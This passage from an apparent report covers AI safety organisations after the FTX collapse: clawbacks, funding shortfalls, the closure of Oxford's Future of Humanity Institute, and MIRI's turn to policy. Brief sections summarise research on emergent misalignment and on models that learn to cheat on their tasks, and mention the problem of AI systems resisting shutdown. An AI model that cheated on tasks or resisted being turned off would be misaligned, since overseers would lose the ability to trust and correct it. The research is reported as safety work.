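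Some grantees outside AI safety also agreed to return money. The news organization ProPublica had received $1.6 million of a three-year, $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation for reporting on pandemic preparedness. It gave up the remaining $3.4 million in December 2022, and ProPublica (2022) later added that it had agreed to return the $1.6 million too.

The estate also pursued some of the other recipients. In October 2023 it asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena against the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit to which FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that the estate wanted details of payments and contracts. An estate makes this kind of request before deciding whether to demand the money. It is unclear whether the Center for AI Safety repaid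 any of it. The sum is more than a fifth of the $30 million that the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety, so whether it was repaid affects any estimate of what the field lost.

The FTX estate sued Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where much of the field's discussion takes place. Lightcone had received about $4 million from FTX in 2022, and Habryka wrote that almost all of it had been spent by the time of the bankruptcy. He offered the estate roughly $700,000 to $900,000, which it rejected without a counter-offer. The estate's complaint named two Lightcone companies and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the charity through which Lightcone received its money. It also asked for another $1 million, a deposit that FTX had put up for a property purchase. Habryka said Lightcone had never owned that money and had tried to help the escrow company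 return it.

The complaint lists six transfers between 3 March and 3 October 2022. Three came before the 90-day window, but all six fall well within the two-year one, so the shorter window made little difference to how much Lightcone might owe. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) records a stipulation for more time that June.

Habryka admitted that Lightcone had ignored some of the estate's letters in 2023. He had spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, nearly all of whom told him to wait, and he came to think this advice was "kind of a mistake". Whether an early reply would have got him a settlement is unclear. His experience shows that a clawback can take much of an executive's time before any money changes hands, which is a particular problem for a small organization with little time to spare.

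Most grantees had received too little to be worth suing. According to a court-appointed examiner's report, quoted in Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*, the estate's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 charitable donations and worked down it from the largest. They had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, and judged that the smallest donations would cost more to pursue than they would bring in. If the $70 million includes the Effective Ventures settlement, that settlement made up well over a third of it. By the Future Fund's own figures, it had made 119 grants of under $50,000 by mid-June 2022, 45% of its grants by number but less than 2% by value.

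Open Philanthropy's legal staff knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received clawback letters. The letters cost the FTX estate almost nothing to send, even to researchers who may have already spent the grant on a year's rent.

The threat mostly ended in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the estate had two years from the bankruptcy to file claims and apparently did not ask for an extension. Grantees who had not been sued by then, and had not signed an agreement pausing the time limit, were probably safe. One grantee in New Zealand pointed out that the limit there is six years, but doubted that an American law firm would hire New Zealand lawyers over a small grant. Another commenter, now fairly sure of keeping the money, gave all of it to charities that help the world's poorest people.

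### Offices, projects and hiring

Lightcone also closed its Berkeley offices in March 2023, only partly because of money. This is the best-documented closure of an AI safety workplace in the months after the collapse.

The offices had opened in August 2021, and perhaps 500 to 600 people had used them, including guests. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* puts their cost at about $110,000 a month for rent, food and contractors. They were the main office for a number of independent researchers and three organizations: FAR, which does alignment research; AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop; and Encultured, a start-up.

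Habryka told the people who worked there that he had lost faith in the community the offices served. He had opened the offices assuming that AI safety researchers and effective altruists were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so helping them grow would be good. He now feared that they were doing harm, for instance by helping to found companies that were racing to build advanced AI. The FTX collapse had given his doubts "a substantial boost", but he had already written a long list of them in October 2022, when FTX still looked sound.

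His account is believable, partly because of that October list, but it leaves out how little choice Lightcone may have had. Lightcone had spent most of its FTX grants on the offices and the two websites. Habryka later wrote that the organization had run out of money by early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. In a 2023 appeal for $3 million to $6 million, Lightcone Infrastructure called funding "quite tight since the collapse of FTX". Lightcone had originally planned to move the offices to a former hotel it was renovating nearby, so the existing rooms might well have closed anyway, and in January 2023 it gave up the replacement.

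The loss to AI safety research seems modest. Lightcone gave its tenants about two months' notice, and the three organizations lost their office space but kept their staff. An office like this mainly adds collaboration between people who would not otherwise have met, and Ben Pace, who ran it with Habryka, thought there had been few new projects of that kind.

Other documented losses are smaller. Howcroft reported that a Cambridge student dropped out after an FTX grant fell through. He also reported that some researchers at leading universities never received promised funds, while others were trying to repay theirs before anyone could order them to. The Topos Institute, a mathematical research nonprofit, turned down its FTX funding. Its *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022) still announced a research retreat for January 2023, so its work continued without the donor.

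Few AI safety groups publicly announced hiring freezes in these months. There may well have been many more freezes, because a group that had lost one promised grant and set another aside would have had less runway and been reckless to hire. But this is an inference, and it doesn't support an estimate of how many there were.

The grantees' silence is weak evidence in either direction, because they had a good reason to keep quiet. Open Philanthropy's lawyers urged people to assume that the estate's lawyers would read anything they wrote online. A director who posted that the group had stopped hiring to protect its FTX money would have told the estate that there was money to collect. Habryka was unusually open, and at least one reader warned him that this might encourage someone to sue.

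### Open Philanthropy's own losses

Open Philanthropy would have become stricter about grants in late 2022 even if FTX had survived. Karnofsky wrote that its available capital had fallen over the previous year, in part because Meta shares had lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022. He added that Meta made up less of Moskovitz and Tuna's holdings than some people supposed, and that press estimates of their wealth were too low because they left out money already in foundations. More people were also asking for grants as the field grew.

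Then FTX failed, and its grantees began applying to other funders. A fall in a funder's investments and the collapse of another funder both make rejection more likely, the first by reducing the number of grants it can afford and the second by increasing the number of applications it receives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder can afford 50 of the 80 good applications it receives, or 63%. If its investments fall and it can afford only 40, the share drops to 50%. If its investments hold up but another funder's collapse sends it 40 more good applications, the share drops to 42%. If both happen, it drops to 33%. Karnofsky did not say how much of the tightening was due to each cause, but the pause, which he called temporary, can be attributed to FTX alone. During the pause, Open Philanthropy continued to honour its existing commitments and made some urgent grants, especially small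 ones.

Readers of his post disagreed about how far standards should rise. One thought that Open Philanthropy should spend considerably more over the following year. Another replied that an FTX grant did not prove a project was good, and that some projects should get only about three months of money to wind down. A third pointed out that the researchers, ideas and vetting remained and only the money was missing, so an extra dollar should do an unusual amount of good. This commenter suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about and funding those first.

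The same commenter also argued that a funder that expects to be less strict next year should relax its standards a little now. Otherwise it will turn down a good project this year and fund a worse one the next, when it could have spent the money earlier on the better project. By this argument, a temporary shortage is a poor reason to raise standards temporarily. But the commenter accepted that standards had to rise somewhat, because the FTX collapse was a surprise and left less money in total for good projects. How much they had to rise depended on whether new donors of that size would appear, which no one knew.

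### How much other funders replaced

Open Philanthropy's emergency round was open to Future Fund grantees who had never received their money and to those who had received it but wanted to set it aside. Open Philanthropy used a short form and at first asked applicants to attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund instead of writing something new. It did not lower its standard for these grants, though it promised to take the value of stability into account. It warned that a sizeable fraction of applications might fail.

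Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 for the career transition plans of individual Future Fund grantees, which is the only published total. At $50,000 each, that would have supported about 15 people. Open Philanthropy lists its grants to organizations separately, so comparing this figure with the $30 million earmarked for AI safety would greatly understate the response. Five months after the round opened, a reader asked on the announcement for the total amount given and received no reply there.

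Judging by the name "career transition grant", at least part of the rescue money helped people leave their projects in an orderly way. Some of them may have moved to other work in AI safety, in which case the field lost only their projects.

Open Philanthropy would not promise to cover clawbacks, a sensible decision that nevertheless left the risk with the people least able to bear it. One reader had suggested that such a guarantee might be cheap and would spare many grantees worry. Another explained why it might be expensive. People probably won't sue a penniless student who injures them, because there is nothing to collect, but they will if the student is insured. A guarantee from a foundation with billions of dollars would likewise have made every small grantee worth suing.

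### Reliance on a few donors

The collapse started an argument about how many donors a field needs. The Future Fund had experimented with spreading decisions among a hundred-odd regrantors who followed their own judgement, but all the money came from one source. A researcher who felt well diversified with grants from three regrantors would have seen all three grants fail on the same day.

The Future Fund's staff described their work as highly continuous with Open Philanthropy's and their view of the world as very similar, so the fund was not a fully independent alternative. A group that both supported was protected if one went bankrupt, but if one funder came to think less of its research, the other probably would too. Such a group was also poorly protected against falling markets. Cryptocurrencies and technology shares both fell steeply in 2022, so the field's two largest sources of money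 shrank in the same year.

*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* concluded that organizations must vet their donors carefully. This is sound advice, but it would have done little to protect the Future Fund's grantees. Professional investors with far better access to FTX's books had missed the fraud, so a nonprofit with four employees was not going to find it.

More cautious budgeting would have helped some groups. A director can wait to hire until a grant arrives, and can ask donors to pay in advance. But a group paid in advance may end up returning the money, as ARC did. A group that FTX had yet to pay could not carry out its plans, but it owed nothing. Spending the money quickly did not protect Lightcone either.

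Groups that already had other donors, as ARC did, were best protected. Few groups can arrange this, because it depends on how many people are willing to give. The Future Fund's collapse in November 2022 left one fewer donor and made Open Philanthropy more important than ever to the other groups. Habryka asked his two largest funders for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Lightcone barely enough to cover its existing bills.

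## The Future of Humanity Institute and smaller groups close or nearly close, 2020–2026

Unlike the FTX grantees, who lost their funding, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford had millions of pounds but lost the right to hire anyone with it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with funding for three years. Its researchers studied existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. AI became one of their main subjects after Bostrom began a book on such risks and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*.

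*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the institute's own account of its rise and end. Anders Sandberg, who had worked there since 2006, warned readers that his history was not unbiased. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter of a journalist's book about people who try to prevent catastrophes, draws on interviews with former staff and some critics. The university answered Ough's detailed questions with a short prepared statement, so the public record leans towards FHI's side.

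### Money the institute could not spend

In its early years FHI employed only three researchers besides Bostrom. Donors gave far more after he published *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times what FHI's main backers (the Oxford Martin School, the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors) had together given it up to 2016.

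FHI's staff grew to about 40 just before the pandemic, not counting interns, summer fellows and visitors. The largest team was the Governance of AI Program, which Allan Dafoe set up in 2017 to study how to manage the development and use of AI. In 2018 FHI started the Research Scholars Programme, which brought in promising young researchers for two years.

All these people were university employees, so the Faculty of Philosophy had to process each appointment and each grant. One FHI administrator jokingly defined a unit of work, "the Oxford", as the 308 emails read and written to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Sandberg says much of the £13.3 million went unspent because the faculty first had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later stopped it altogether.

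FHI's long financial runway did not protect it, because its host institution could forbid the spending. The 2018 grant alone would have paid for 40 posts for about four years if each had cost £80,000 a year.

### How a hiring freeze emptied the institute

The faculty froze hiring and fundraising starting in 2020, according to the closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and writes that it came as a shock. But in 2019, some staff had listed threats to FHI's survival in a shared document and voted on them. Many of the suggestions concerned trouble with administrators, including a hiring freeze.

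The hiring pauses at many universities during the pandemic do not explain a freeze lasting years. The Global Priorities Institute, a younger group in the same faculty with some of the same funders, could still recruit.

The freeze was so damaging because FHI's researchers were on two- or three-year contracts. Oxford made it nearly impossible to dismiss people, so FHI used short contracts to take chances on unusual candidates and part with those who did not fit. Sandberg estimates that FHI offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired. Before the freeze, it replaced the rest with new hires.

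The table shows how a group of 40 shrinks when recruitment stops. It compares three-year contracts, assumed to expire at an even pace, with permanent posts whose holders leave at 15% a year.

| Years after the freeze | Permanent posts | Three-year contracts, 30% extended | Three-year contracts, none extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 34 | 31 | 27 |
| 2 | 29 | 21 | 13 |
| 3 | 25 | 12 | 0 |

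If FHI's 40 staff were on three-year contracts, about 13 contracts would end each year. If FHI extended 30% of those, four people would stay and nine would leave. Before the hiring freeze, it would have needed nine recruits a year to remain at 40. Under the freeze, the group would shrink to 12 in three years, or in two years if contracts lasted two years.

The 30% is a rough guess for normal years, when FHI chose whom to keep. During a freeze, FHI would have had reason to keep more people if the faculty allowed it, and the faculty did agree to occasional exceptions. But some people left before their contracts ended, and in 2021 the entire Governance of AI Program left to become an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The decline therefore had more than one cause, and the freeze kept FHI from making up the losses.

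Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. The programme, already unable to take new scholars, then mostly halted. When Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs, left in June 2022, FHI had as many staff as when she arrived in 2017. The faculty lent the institute a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. FHI also lost the ability to update its own website that year. By early 2023 only a handful of researchers remained.

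In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew their contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

### The institute's account and the university's

Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". A university spokesperson quoted in Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* said that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures" for research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. In a statement in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, the university called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. Bostrom told Ough that the reason the university gave him was a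 lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute.

The two sides agree that administrative capacity was lacking. Sandberg says the faculty had too few administrators to process FHI's hiring, which is much the same as a lack of operational bandwidth. They disagree about who was at fault, and several former staff members put a good part of the blame on FHI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of FHI's staff, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived in 2011, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. By his account, a monthly meeting with the man was enough to get FHI nearly everything it wanted. Cotton-Barratt made a similar complaint in his resignation letter. He praised Bostrom as an intellectual leader but said that he delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations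 with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it was well-meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an earlier magazine version of the chapter, Ough gives an example of what annoyed the faculty. FHI bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. If administrators' time was the scarce resource, even a minor dispute like this used up some of the time FHI needed for its appointments. Sandberg concedes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality".

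Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The faculty could reasonably ask why it should spend limited staff time on a group of mostly non-philosophers whose best work it had no particular reason to admire.

Press coverage of the closure focused on a scandal instead. In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, with an apology, because he knew a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

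The freeze began more than two years before the email came out, so the email cannot have caused it. The fall of FTX, some of whose allies had courted FHI's staff, cannot have caused it either. Someone the university consulted when reviewing FHI's position wrote, in a discussion titled *FHI has shut down yesterday*, that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the email came out. The scandal could still have influenced the decision in late 2023 not to renew contracts. Bostrom said he asked about this and the university told him the scandal had played no part. Oxford has not disputed his account.

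### Failed rescues

FHI's senior staff considered several solutions. Bostrom could keep leading the research while a chief executive took over management, or the institute could join one of Oxford's colleges, move to the Faculty of Physics or leave the university. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to urge the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was poorly received. They suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the move to Physics, but Ough reports no evidence for this.

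Leaving Oxford was the only option that did not depend for long on the university's goodwill, but staff were reluctant to give up the connection. GovAI did leave, and Sandberg describes it as a great success. FHI as a whole might not have done as well. Governments and companies increasingly wanted advice on GovAI's subject, but FHI's researchers also studied interstellar settlement and mind uploading, for which an Oxford affiliation probably helped more. Even so, FHI would have had three years to look for funding and premises. Bostrom told Ough for the magazine article that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

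### The work that stopped and where the people went

In 2020 FHI researchers ran a COVID-19 forecasting service that reached 10,000 users a day and advised officials from several governments. Jan Kulveit, who led the forecasting, wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which might have given warning of a second wave. The expansion never happened. A philanthropic funder offered to pay for it, but the university would have found the money too difficult to accept, partly because the project needed outside software engineers.

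Most of the researchers, however, continued in the same field:

- Toby Ord, the author of a well-known book on existential risk, and Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, were by 2025 at Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and has no tie to the university.
- Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm.
- Bostrom became principal researcher at a body called the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.
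- Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on AI safety at FHI since 2011, co-founded a start-up that aims to build safer AI.
- Eric Drexler, an engineer who had stayed to the end, carried on with AI governance and strategy.

Dozens of other alumni work for AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, according to Ough. Many had left long before the freeze, so they are better evidence of FHI's influence than of what happened to the people it lost. Sandberg writes that the junior researchers who left during the freeze "have gone on to great things", but he gives no numbers.

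The field therefore probably lost few people on net. But for several years FHI employed far fewer than the 40 people it could have, and its closure cost the field an unusual workplace. FHI's researchers did not have to teach, were under little pressure to publish in the usual journals, and could take up a subject because it seemed important. Oxford did not abandon the subject, and within four months it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with entirely new staff.

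### AI Safety Support and the fund that had not decided

AI Safety Support ran a newsletter and a Slack workspace for alignment researchers, offered them free health coaching, and acted as a fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing grants for projects that were not legal entities. It announced its closure in 2023, and lack of money seems to have been the main cause.

In a comment on *Shutting Down AI Safety Support*, someone from the charity wrote that it had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to many small AI safety projects. An individual donor who could have paid for a whole year of the charity's work hesitated because the fund had not yet decided. The donor assumed that the fund had plenty of money and must therefore have some concern about the charity. In fact the fund was short of money, and the commenter believed it would already have rejected an application that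 fell below its normal standard.

If that is right, the donor should have drawn the opposite conclusion from the delay. In an example with invented numbers, the donor at first thinks there is a 60% chance that the charity deserves funding. If the fund has plenty of money, it approves most good applications quickly, so after some weeks only 20% of the good applicants are still waiting, along with 60% of the weak ones. The donor's estimate should then fall to 33%. If the fund is short of money, it rejects most weak applications quickly and holds the good ones until it can pay for them. With all the good applicants and 20% of the weak ones still waiting, the estimate should rise to 88%.

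The fund could have told the donor which situation applied with a single sentence about its finances. That might not have saved the charity, since the donor could have had other doubts. The account also comes from an interested party. But the episode shows how a group can fail without any funder refusing it.

The Slack workspace stayed open after the announcement. Moderating it took little work, and the charity hoped to find someone else to take it over. Losing a fiscal sponsor is more disruptive, because each project it houses has to find a new sponsor before it can receive its next grant.

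### The Global Priorities Institute closes too

Ough pointed to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as proof that an unconventional research group could survive in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He described it as "less zany than FHI, and more academically legible". GPI closed at the end of July 2025, the same year his book came out.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018 to study how to do the most good, using philosophy, economics and psychology. AI was only one of its subjects, but its researchers did some work directly on safety. Elliott Thornley, for instance, wrote on the shutdown problem, the problem of designing AI systems that will not resist being turned off. GPI also trained economists before their doctorates and placed them at universities including MIT, Stanford and Chicago.

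GPI gave no reason in its closing notice. Its director had resigned earlier for personal reasons, and funding had become somewhat less plentiful, but nothing on record connects either fact to the closure. The faculty seems an unlikely cause, despite what happened to FHI, because GPI had published in journals that philosophers respect and had been allowed to recruit when FHI was not. GPI wrote that a community of interested researchers would continue many threads of the work, but it did not name a successor.

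### The Center on Long-Term Risk stalls and plans to grow

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a nonprofit that works on s-risks, the risks that advanced AI could lead to suffering on an enormous scale. Much of its research is on preventing destructive conflicts between powerful AI systems. CLR got into trouble because it lost its leaders.

Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2025. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor became research director in his place, but Taylor left in August. Cook stayed on, with Niels Warncke leading the experimental research. The center reports that staff departures in 2024 and 2025 significantly affected its community building, which involves finding and supporting people who might be interested in s-risks. It kept essential functions going and gave the rest a lower priority.

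CLR's research was not affected in the same way. The group had contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, in which models trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour began to behave maliciously in general. In 2025 it led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction to behave badly, so the model associates the bad behaviour with the instruction and is less likely to show it when the instruction is absent. Anthropic found that the technique prevented misalignment that a model would otherwise have developed by learning to cheat on its tasks.

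A small group under strain usually protects its current projects and cuts the activities that bring in future staff, which is sensible for a year but makes the next round of hiring harder. CLR, however, kept its summer research fellowship, and its one reported hire of 2025, Daniel Tan, came from that program.

For 2026, CLR planned to hire three to five people: one to three experimental researchers, a researcher to study when it would be safe to act on its ideas, and a coordinator to rebuild the community work. It asked donors for $400,000 to pay for the expansion and keep reserves equal to 12 months of spending.

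Keeping such reserves makes growth expensive. Suppose a new researcher costs $150,000 a year and existing donations just cover existing costs. CLR would need $150,000 for the first year's pay and another $150,000 to keep a full year of spending in reserve. At that rate, $400,000 would cover one hire and part of a second, though lower pay, later starting dates or other income would stretch it further. By the end of 2025, CLR had stabilized and made one hire, but the larger recovery was still only planned.

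### Whether some closures are healthy

FHI had people and money but lacked permission, AI Safety Support had useful services but no money, and CLR had money and active projects but had lost its leaders. Only CLR could fix its problem mainly by its own efforts, which may be why it alone still exists.

Other groups gave up work because the people doing it no longer believed in it. MIRI's leaders dropped their 2017 research while they still had funds, and Lightcone closed its Berkeley offices partly because it had doubts about the community it served. Closures like these are easier to call healthy, because the people who made the decision knew the work best and often had reasons to carry on.

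There is a case for letting groups close even when their projects haven't failed. Sandberg writes that organizations can lose their mission and become "self-perpetuating users of resources" that others could put to better use. He thinks FHI at least "did not live past its time". Its method had always been to take up a neglected subject, show that researchers could make progress on it, and pass it on when others were ready. By 2024, AI companies and governments had teams working on questions that FHI had helped to raise. At a pub gathering to mourn FHI, Ord said that perhaps nothing would replace it and that perhaps this was fine.

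Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that a good part of its research was low quality and perhaps harmful to understanding global risks. If she is right, the field gained when FHI's people moved to places with closer supervision.

But the university closed FHI for reasons other than bad research. It praised the institute's contribution and, according to Bostrom, cited its own administrative limits. Sandberg thinks FHI could have achieved far more than it did. Closures for such reasons remove good and bad groups alike, so they can improve a field only by luck. The people FHI lost found good jobs because other organizations were growing, and in a worse year many of them might have left the field.

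The freeze also delayed any benefits that closing FHI might have had, such as freeing its staff to start elsewhere and its donors to fund something new. Part of a large grant sat unspent while the remaining researchers waited in what Hammond called "this weird limbo". If Oxford believed in 2020 that it could not manage the institute, an orderly wind-down that year would have been kinder and cheaper than freezing it for three and a half years.

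The opposing view is that outsiders cannot judge small groups reliably. A group of three or four people has a short record, and one departure can change its quality completely. Reviewers who lack time to investigate will rely on one another's opinions, as AI Safety Support's donor did. They are also likely to undervalue strange subjects. Sandberg recalls that many of FHI's topics once drew "sneers of derision". A reviewer in 2005 who looked for an established discipline, a track record and a clear target would have found none at FHI.

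This argument proves less than its supporters might hope. If reviewers cannot recognize good small groups, they cannot recognize bad ones either, so keeping every group open would fund both. The argument does support inexpensive changes to how funders behave, such as telling applicants when a delay is about money and giving rejected groups enough notice to hand over their work.

In 2026 EA Funds, which also runs the Long-Term Future Fund, tried to give its reviewers more time by announcing a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team. Its leader, Lowe Lundin, had previously run an AI grantmaking programme at another foundation. Full-time staff should be able to answer applications sooner, but they will still have little evidence to judge by when a few people with no track record propose a subject that nobody else is studying.

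## MIRI ends its agent foundations team and grows again around policy, 2023–2026

MIRI parted with its agent foundations researchers in 2024 because its leaders no longer believed that this kind of mathematics would produce useful results before someone built an AI smarter than people. They had decided to spend most of their effort persuading governments to stop anyone from building one. MIRI had enough money to keep the researchers, and no university was obstructing it as Oxford had obstructed FHI.

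### The argument for a halt

Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, set out the new strategy in January 2024. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI smarter than people may be only a few years away. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate for AGI was nine years.
2. If developers build it with anything like today's understanding, it will very likely cause human extinction, because nobody knows how to give such a system aims that people could live with.
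3. Alignment researchers, at MIRI or anywhere else, are very unlikely to fix this in time.
4. An international agreement to halt progress towards such AI would buy time, and since ChatGPT the public and politicians have been more willing to hear the case for one.
5. MIRI should therefore put communication and policy ahead of research.

Bourgon thought that policy work would very probably fail too, but that every other plan he knew of had worse odds. If governments would not agree to a halt now, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

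A simple formula shows what the comparison depends on:

*chance of success = (chance of a halt × chance that research succeeds during it) + (chance of no halt × chance that research succeeds anyway)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt has a 5% chance of happening, and that research has a 50% chance of succeeding with a halt and a 1% chance without one. The overall chance of success is then about 3.5%. Doubling the chance of a halt raises it to 5.9%, while doubling the chance that research succeeds without one raises it to 4.4%, so MIRI should work on the halt. But if research has only a 10% chance of succeeding during a halt, the overall chance starts at about 1.5%. Doubling the chance of a halt then raises it to 1.9%, while doubling the chance that research succeeds without one raises it to 2.4%, so MIRI should work on research instead. To justify its strategy, MIRI therefore needs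 some account of what people would do during a halt.

Soares and Yudkowsky hold the unusual view that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment. They think people should first find ways to make human minds more capable, for instance by running them on computers, and the enhanced people would then work on alignment. Critics replied that this technology is decades away, which is a much bigger problem if a halt to AI development lasts five years than if it is indefinite.

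The fourth step relied on events that had surprised MIRI. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium, and his article was the magazine's most viewed web page for a week. That December, Senate leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum by asking attendees, including Bourgon, how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

Later events have supported this step. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier AI work, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a weekly roundup of AI news, said people were "finally" saying aloud that AI might kill everyone. By November, MIRI could cite calls from AI chief executives and over a thousand employees for a potential slowdown.

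Discussion is still far from producing a treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders, who hosted a forum on the subject in April 2026, said there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate.

### Where other researchers disagree

Some researchers reject the second step. According to MIRI's *July 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth guessed that he and Yudkowsky differ mainly over whether an AI would think in concepts similar to ours. If it would, engineers might be able to find a concept such as consent inside the system and build its goals around it. Yudkowsky answered that he expected similar concepts where an AI is predicting the natural world, but larger differences where values are involved.

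Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope disagreed more flatly in late 2023, arguing that developers have far more control over an AI than a parent has over a child because they can read and change every weight in its neural network. MIRI usually replies that access to the weights is of limited use while nobody can read a system's aims from them. The strength of that reply depends on how quickly researchers learn to interpret the weights and whether they can do so in systems smarter than themselves.

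Others accept that the danger is serious but doubt the conclusion, including one of Bourgon's colleagues, who dissented in a footnote to the strategy. This colleague expected little regulation within one to three years and thought MIRI's advantage lay in research. The colleague thought government scientists and decision makers at AI companies needed strong technical arguments more than public appeals, and that MIRI was unusually well placed to supply those arguments.

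A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter saw no clear route to the nearly complete, indefinite halt that the plan seemed to need, and expected other countries to recruit the United States' researchers if it stopped. The commenter also complained that MIRI spent too little time answering informed critics. Another commenter replied that few organizations had debated their critics more, and that MIRI should now focus on powerful people who are new to the issue, such as policymakers, whose questions differ from those of LessWrong readers. This seems right in the short run for an organization seeking a treaty, though policymakers eventually ask other experts whether MIRI is credible.

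### The end of the agent foundations team

The same newsletter announced that Scott Garrabrant and others on the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that as AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had grown more pessimistic about its chances of producing significant results in time.

Senior managers considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding. MIRI would have been the group's fiscal sponsor, as it was for AI Impacts. The managers gave no detailed reason for rejecting either option.

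A commenter found the second rejection hard to understand. They argued that a halt is meant to buy time for something, so MIRI ought to want this research to continue, and that even enhanced humans would presumably be glad of the earlier work. Rob Bensinger of MIRI's communications team replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He thought it good that agent foundations research existed, but said MIRI's leaders did not collectively have enough hope in it to keep supporting it themselves.

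A lack of money can't have been what kept MIRI from retaining the researchers. If four such researchers cost $150,000 a year each, keeping them would have added $600,000 to a budget of about $5.6 million. MIRI ended that year with reserves of about $16 million and expected to spend up to $7 million in 2025. At that rate, the extra salaries would have shortened its runway from about 27 months to 25.

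Abram Demski, one of the researchers affected, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured any funding. Discussions about the team's future, followed by grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. People inside and outside MIRI advised him to continue roughly the same research, and he intended to.

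His main subject was "tiling", the question of when a self-modifying agent will preserve certain properties, such as those that keep it safe. Suppose an AI that never deletes files without permission writes a more capable version of itself. It can't check every decision the new version will make, because if it could, it would already be as capable as the new version. It has to trust the new version on general grounds, such as an understanding of the new version's goals.

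If an agent acts only on what it can prove, and wants to hand over to a successor that uses the same rules of proof, it must first prove that whatever those rules prove is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself. The agent can prove this about a successor that uses weaker rules, but then each generation reasons less well than the one before. Researchers on tiling look for conditions under which an agent can trust its successor without this decline.

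Demski wanted such results in order to learn when AI systems will preserve safety properties in the systems they build. He also wanted to learn when people can justifiably trust an AI, since they too have to judge something they can't predict in detail. In *TsviBT's Shortform* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also did this kind of research at MIRI, gives a further reason to study stability under self-change. He argues that a highly capable mind must keep changing deeply as it gains knowledge, so a safety property that holds only while the mind stays as it is would not protect anyone for long.

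Demski also said that secret research at MIRI had left him feeling somewhat burned out. The idea was always that "something would happen" if the researchers came up with anything good enough, but he never knew what. He thought the lack of outside feedback slowed research significantly, though he acknowledged that some people at MIRI disagreed. This supports the suspicion that secrecy also hurt the 2017 programme, but Demski did not say which projects he had in mind.

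### Where the researchers went

MIRI's announcement named only Garrabrant, so the rest of the team's membership has to be inferred from other sources. An old MIRI staff page, *Our Team*, lists five people with closely related research interests but does not assign them to teams.

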